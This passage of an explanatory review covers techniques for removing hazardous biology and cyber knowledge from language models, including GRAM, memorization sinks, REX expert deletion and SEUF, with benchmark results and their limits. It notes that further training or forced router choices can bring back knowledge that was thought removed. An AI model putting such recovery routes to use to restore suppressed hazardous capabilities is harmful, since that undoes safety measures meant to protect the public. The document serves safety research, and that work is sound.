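Another test separated the effect of the training method from that of the module type. At 100 million parameters, GRAM performed about the same whether its modules were extra neurons or LoRA adapters. Fine-tuning a frozen model also gave similar results with either type. The module type therefore mattered little, and the results depended on when each part was trained and on which text.

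This favors LoRA for a developer with good labels and little hazardous data, since LoRA is simpler and doesn't change the main training run. GRAM is more useful when many labels are missing, because with LoRA, unlabeled hazardous text trains the base model before it is frozen, and no adapter can undo that training. Roland and colleagues list as an open question whether GRAM's two advantages will hold outside these experiments.

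### What Memorization Sinks adds

Strict separation also has drawbacks. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, studied the related problem of removing passages that a model has memorized because they occur many times in its training data. They first tried a version of gradient masking in which repeated passages could update only a set of memorization neurons and all other text updated the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, because most of the network could learn nothing general from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorization neurons also harmed its predictions on new text, and the harm grew as training went on, because the two sets of neurons had adapted to each other despite learning from different text.

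Their alternative gives every repeated passage its own small set of "sink" neurons, active only when the model reads that passage. The shared neurons are always active and learn from all the text. Between two appearances of a passage, training on other text overwrites whatever the shared neurons had memorized of it but leaves its sink neurons mostly unchanged. Over many repetitions, the sink neurons accumulate the passage's details, while the shared neurons keep what is useful across passages.

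Switching off the sinks in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters closed more than half of the gap between the loss on repeated passages and the loss on new ones. The models still predicted new text as well as ordinary models did. Training can therefore isolate much of a model's memorization without preventing shared learning, but nearly half of the gap may have remained, which would be too much for a hazardous capability.

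*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the idea to about six million Wikipedia articles in a 1-billion-parameter model. Each article activates 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. Articles can share neurons but almost never have the same set, so the model does not need a separate module for each one. Turning off an article's neurons removed most facts that appeared only in that article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere.

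That selectivity is useful for a copyright claim but a problem for virology. A dangerous technique usually appears in many papers, so giving each paper its own sink would leave the technique in the shared neurons, and removing any one paper's sink would not remove it. The developer would have to assign all the virology papers to a single source before training. The researchers similarly treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that sink off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model never trained on them, while further training undid the unlearning method NPO within ten steps. But the books' plot is easier to isolate than virology, because little else in the training data depends on it.

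### Limits before a real release

After a chatbot learns to predict text, it goes through instruction tuning and other training before release. Nobody has worked out how to do this with a GRAM model without weakening the separation. If the virology module is on during instruction tuning, training on answers about viruses may store some of the module's knowledge in the main network. If the module is off, it may no longer work with the main network after tuning. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same problem open for their sinks.

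The evidence for SGTM and GRAM also comes almost entirely from how well models predict text. In sample sentences, removing a GRAM module mainly raised the loss on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission". This pattern would appear whether the model had lost the knowledge or only some vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, and neither study tested whether a model could complete a hazardous task. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

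Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and says it is not sure it ever will. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, and fitting the method into a full-scale training system would take considerable engineering.

### What these models reveal about ordinary ones

SGTM and GRAM show that a network can be trained to keep much of its knowledge of a subject in a small part and still work well when that part is removed, but they do not show that ordinary training produces this separation.

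One of GRAM's control experiments comes close to testing what happens when nothing keeps a subject out of the main network. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the four special topics could update the main network. Before retraining, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69 when the text never updated the main network and 0.89 when it always did. After retraining, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.97. Even when the text always updated the main network, each topic had its own module that learned from every story on that topic, yet after the module was deleted, a little retraining brought the model almost level with an ordinary one. If knowledge spreads this readily when each topic has its own module, there is little reason to expect it to gather in one place in a model without modules.

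Ghosal and colleagues found a similar difficulty in ordinary training. They trained a small model on 100 stories that each appeared 128 times, then tried to prune the neurons that had memorized them. This damaged the model's general ability more than pruning away memorized strings of random tokens. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not converge to the solution that keeps memorized text separate from general features. They attribute the difficulty to natural text resembling the rest of the training data, which leads training to store both in the same parts of the network. Text about hazardous virology is more like the stories than the random strings, so it may be similarly hard to remove.

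## Moving knowledge into removable experts in a trained model

SGTM and GRAM have to be part of a model's training from the start, so they can't be applied to an existing model. But many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, whose parallel feed-forward blocks (the experts) are easy to remove. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers with 256 experts each. In each layer, a router picks eight experts to process each token.

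The router multiplies each token's activations by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. The experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. A developer can delete an expert by removing its weights and its row of the matrix, and the router then chooses from the rest. If the router sent virology to experts that handled nothing else, deleting those experts would be an easy way to remove the model's virology knowledge.

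### Use is weak evidence of knowledge

Models use some experts more on some subjects, but an expert can be heavily used on virology questions without storing any knowledge of virology. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions from nine fields through three models. In the layers they describe, two to five experts received up to 70.5% of the routing weight, whatever the field. These experts responded to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the". Switching them off in one layer at a time cut one model's share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, though the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off random or equally active experts. They also recorded routing only at the last token of each question, where questions on different subjects may look much alike, so they may have overestimated how much the fields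 share experts.

The router is a linear map, so it sends tokens with similar activations to similar experts, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. Those similarities may or may not follow subject boundaries. For each expert in two models, *RouterInterp* (2026) examined 20 features associated with the expert's use and found that they fell into about 11 separate clusters on average.

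In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that contributed most to processing each of several kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, about 14% of experts held 83% of the neurons identified for only one kind of text. The more of these neurons an expert held for a given kind of text, the more its use on that text tended to exceed its use on other text, with a median correlation of 0.57. This difference in use is therefore a better clue to which experts hold a subject's neurons than how much the experts are used on that subject overall.

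Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, tested a similar idea by switching experts off. They asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly. They excluded experts that were active on many questions and subtracted each expert's average use in each language. Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made one model lose 48.0% of its correct answers and the other 35.5%, compared with 5.0% and 4.4% for random sets of the same size.

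So a few experts can matter a lot for one fact. But most of the experts found for each question were unique to it, so a subject with thousands of facts could draw on much of the network. More than half of the correct answers also stayed correct, perhaps because the models reached them through other experts. Bandarkar and colleagues add that an expert may help retrieve a fact without storing it.

### Ranking experts by the difference

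In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory present REX, a method that adds new experts to a trained model, tries to move the hazardous knowledge into them, and then deletes them rather than existing experts. The new experts start as copies of old ones. To choose which to copy, the researchers count how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general educational web pages, and rank the experts by the difference.

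Here is an invented example with four experts:

| Expert | Selected on hazardous text | Selected on general text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 6% | 24 |
| C | 18% | 3% | 15 |
| D | 10% | 22% | −12 |

Suppose there is room for two copies. Ranking by use on hazardous text alone would select A and B, but A is used heavily on all text, so its copy would probably carry little that is specific to virology. Ranking by the difference selects B and C. Choosing C over A also limits the harm from REX's next step, which weakens the copied experts, because weakening C would affect only 3% of general tokens, compared with 58% for A.

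The difference can only filter out what the general text covers. If the router also selects expert B for 28% of the tokens in harmless biology papers, then B is a biology expert, but general web pages contain too little biology to reveal that.

### REX step by step

For hazardous biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the procedure was:

1. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference in every layer, along with their router rows. This adds 320 experts.
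2. Scale the eight originals down by half. At full strength they would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens, while setting them to zero would severely damage general ability.
3. Train on 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text, with masked updates. Hazardous text can change only the copies and the routers. General text can change only the original experts and the routers, and the routers cannot select the copies while processing it. The rest of the network stays frozen.
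4. During this training, add two losses that steer hazardous text toward the copies and general text away from them.
5. Delete the copies and their router rows.
6. Clean up what remains with a light round of the unlearning method RMU, applied to the experts in three early layers.

One of the routing losses controls how much weight the copies receive. If z is their average share of the routing weight, the loss is

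6 × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

If the copies receive 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and it is zero once they receive 75%.

A copy with very little weight can still take one of the eight places on general text. The other loss therefore compares scores:

max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here s is the score of the eighth-ranked original expert and h is the score of the highest-ranked copy. If s is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero only when h is at least 0.1 below s.

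The steering worked in all three models Jin and colleagues tested. The copies' share of the routing weight on hazardous biology rose from 17–27% before training to 65–76% after it.

"Relocation" overstates what happened in Qwen3.5, however. The researchers set the learning rate of the copied experts to zero, so the copies still held only what their sources had held before the copying. The training only directed hazardous text to the copies and let the original experts drift away from that text.

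### Results on Qwen3.5

| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After REX, with the copies attached | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| After REX, with the copies deleted | 32.4 | 77.2 |

Deleting the copies from the REX model lowers its biology score by 48.4 points and its MMLU score by 2.9. The total drop in MMLU from the original model is 5.2 points.

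Accuracy fell most in subjects close to the target. On MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, it fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while on all other subjects it fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. One would expect this if the ranking had picked out biology experts in general.

Jin and colleagues then trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The REX model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU alone, which had been the best of nine rival methods before this training, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. With chance subtracted, the REX model ended with 31% of the original model's score and the RMU model with 92%. REX did less well on another model, Intern-S2. The score there rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, about half of the original Intern-S2's score after the same correction.

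### Deleting random experts instead

Deleting eight experts from every layer might damage a model regardless of what those experts hold. To check this, Jin and colleagues took the Intern-S2 model before cleanup, kept the copies, and deleted eight random original experts from each layer. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Experts deleted from Intern-S2 | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
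| None | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| Random, average of five seeds | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Copies | 64.3 | 82.3 |

The five random deletions gave biology scores between 77.9% and 80.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so chance does not explain the 15-point drop from deleting the copies.

But the control matches the copies only in number and layer. After the steering, the copies carried at least 65% of the routing weight on hazardous text, leaving at most 35% for the 256 original experts in each layer. Eight random experts would carry about 1% on average, too little for a fair comparison. A closer match would be to copy eight random experts, steer hazardous text to the copies in the same way, and then delete them. The researchers also ran this control on only one model and one subject.

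Another experiment on Intern-S2 used only the masked updates on hazardous text, without the routing losses or the ban on selecting copies for general text. Deleting the copies then left a biology score of 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full method. The two omitted parts therefore lowered the score by only about four more points, in one run of each version.

### How much the cleanup contributes

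In Qwen3.5, deleting the copies without the cleanup left a biology score of 62.9%. With chance subtracted, the model kept 65% of its original score, so most of the measured knowledge was still in the rest of the network. A third model, Gemma 4, kept 84%. Deletion had the smallest effect on Gemma 4's cybersecurity score, which fell by 1.5 points.

The table separates the two steps for Qwen3.5. "Further training" is the same 250 million tokens of instructions.

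| Procedure | WMDP biology (%) | After further training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup only, on the original model | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| Copies deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | – |
| Copies deleted, cleanup, then further training | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Copies deleted, cleanup, copies reattached for further training and deleted again | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Before further training, the cleanup alone achieves most of the full method's effect, and it leaves MMLU at 81.8%, against 77.2% for the full method. REX makes the effect more durable. Further training almost erased the effect of the cleanup on the original model, but it raised the model without copies only to 63.0%, nearly the same as that model's score before the cleanup. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern (64.6% against 64.3%). In both models, further training seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of the deletion.

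The headline 42.8% depends on reattaching the copies during further training. A developer can do that before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the 63.0% is more relevant to them. Jin and colleagues do not report what happens when someone trains the final public model again. They also did not retrain it on biology text, which would be a much harder test than instructions with the life sciences taken out.

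The cleanup also makes the 48.4-point gap harder to interpret. Deleting the copies before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points. Reattaching them afterward raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which the researchers take as evidence that the copies store the knowledge. But the cleanup scrambled experts in three early layers, and the reattached copies may raise the score by letting hazardous text bypass those experts, which would make knowledge that had stayed in later layers usable again. Reattaching copies in only those three layers would show how much of the recovery comes from this bypass.

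### What the multiple-choice scores can show

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge only with WMDP's four-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues got 46% by always picking the longest answer. That is higher than the scores of 32.4% and 42.8%, which suggests that the cleanup partly works by interfering with the model's answers. Guessing by answer length may also make the remaining knowledge look larger than it is. If a model without the knowledge would score 46% instead of 25%, the share left in Qwen3.5 before the cleanup falls from 65% to 45%.

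A model may also use different parts to choose an answer and to write one. Zhou and colleagues compared the neurons that contributed most to multiple-choice text with those that contributed most to written-answer text with similar content. The two sets overlapped by about 35% on average, while sets from different samples in the same format overlapped by 61–67%. If a model loses the ability to pick the right option on a virology question, that may therefore be weak evidence that it can no longer explain a laboratory method.

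### SEUF and unlearning inside one expert

An earlier method, SEUF, uses experts only to decide where to unlearn. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it after finding that ordinary unlearning makes routers switch to other experts. Training then damages experts that had little to do with the subject being unlearned, while the original ones may keep their knowledge. This happened even when they froze the routers, because changes in earlier layers alter the inputs to later routers.

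SEUF averages each expert's routing weight on the forget text, picks the highest-ranked expert in the model, and confines unlearning to that expert and its router. An extra loss keeps the router selecting that expert. Because the ranking doesn't use general text, SEUF could pick an expert like A in the example above.

Applying RMU to all of Qwen1.5-MoE lowered its WMDP score from 41.9% to 26.1%, but also lowered its MMLU score from 59.8% to 35.6%. With SEUF, RMU changed only 0.06% of the parameters, and the model scored 25.4% on WMDP and 53.5% on MMLU. Targeting a random expert instead gave 35.1% on WMDP, so the choice of expert seemed to matter. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, targeting a random expert lowered the WMDP score slightly further than targeting the chosen one, to 27.2% against 28.6%, and lowered MMLU by 2.4 points more. A random expert is unlikely to hold most of a model's hazardous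 knowledge, so unlearning there probably works by disrupting later layers.

Later work disputes the choice of a single expert. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge survives in the other experts the model originally used, and that someone with access to the weights can force the router to send questions to them. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) add that the experts most involved in unlearning often get the least protection. If an expert receives 20% of forget tokens but only 2% of retain tokens, this difference gives the forget term ten times the weight of the retain term there. Their method selects several experts and gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach them.

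All of these methods overwrite experts that stay in the model, so later training can undo the changes. REX permanently deletes its copies, but the original experts and the shared layers remain, and in Qwen3.5 these held most of the knowledge that WMDP measured. Jin and colleagues did not include SEUF among their nine rival methods, so their results don't show how SEUF would compare after the same further training.
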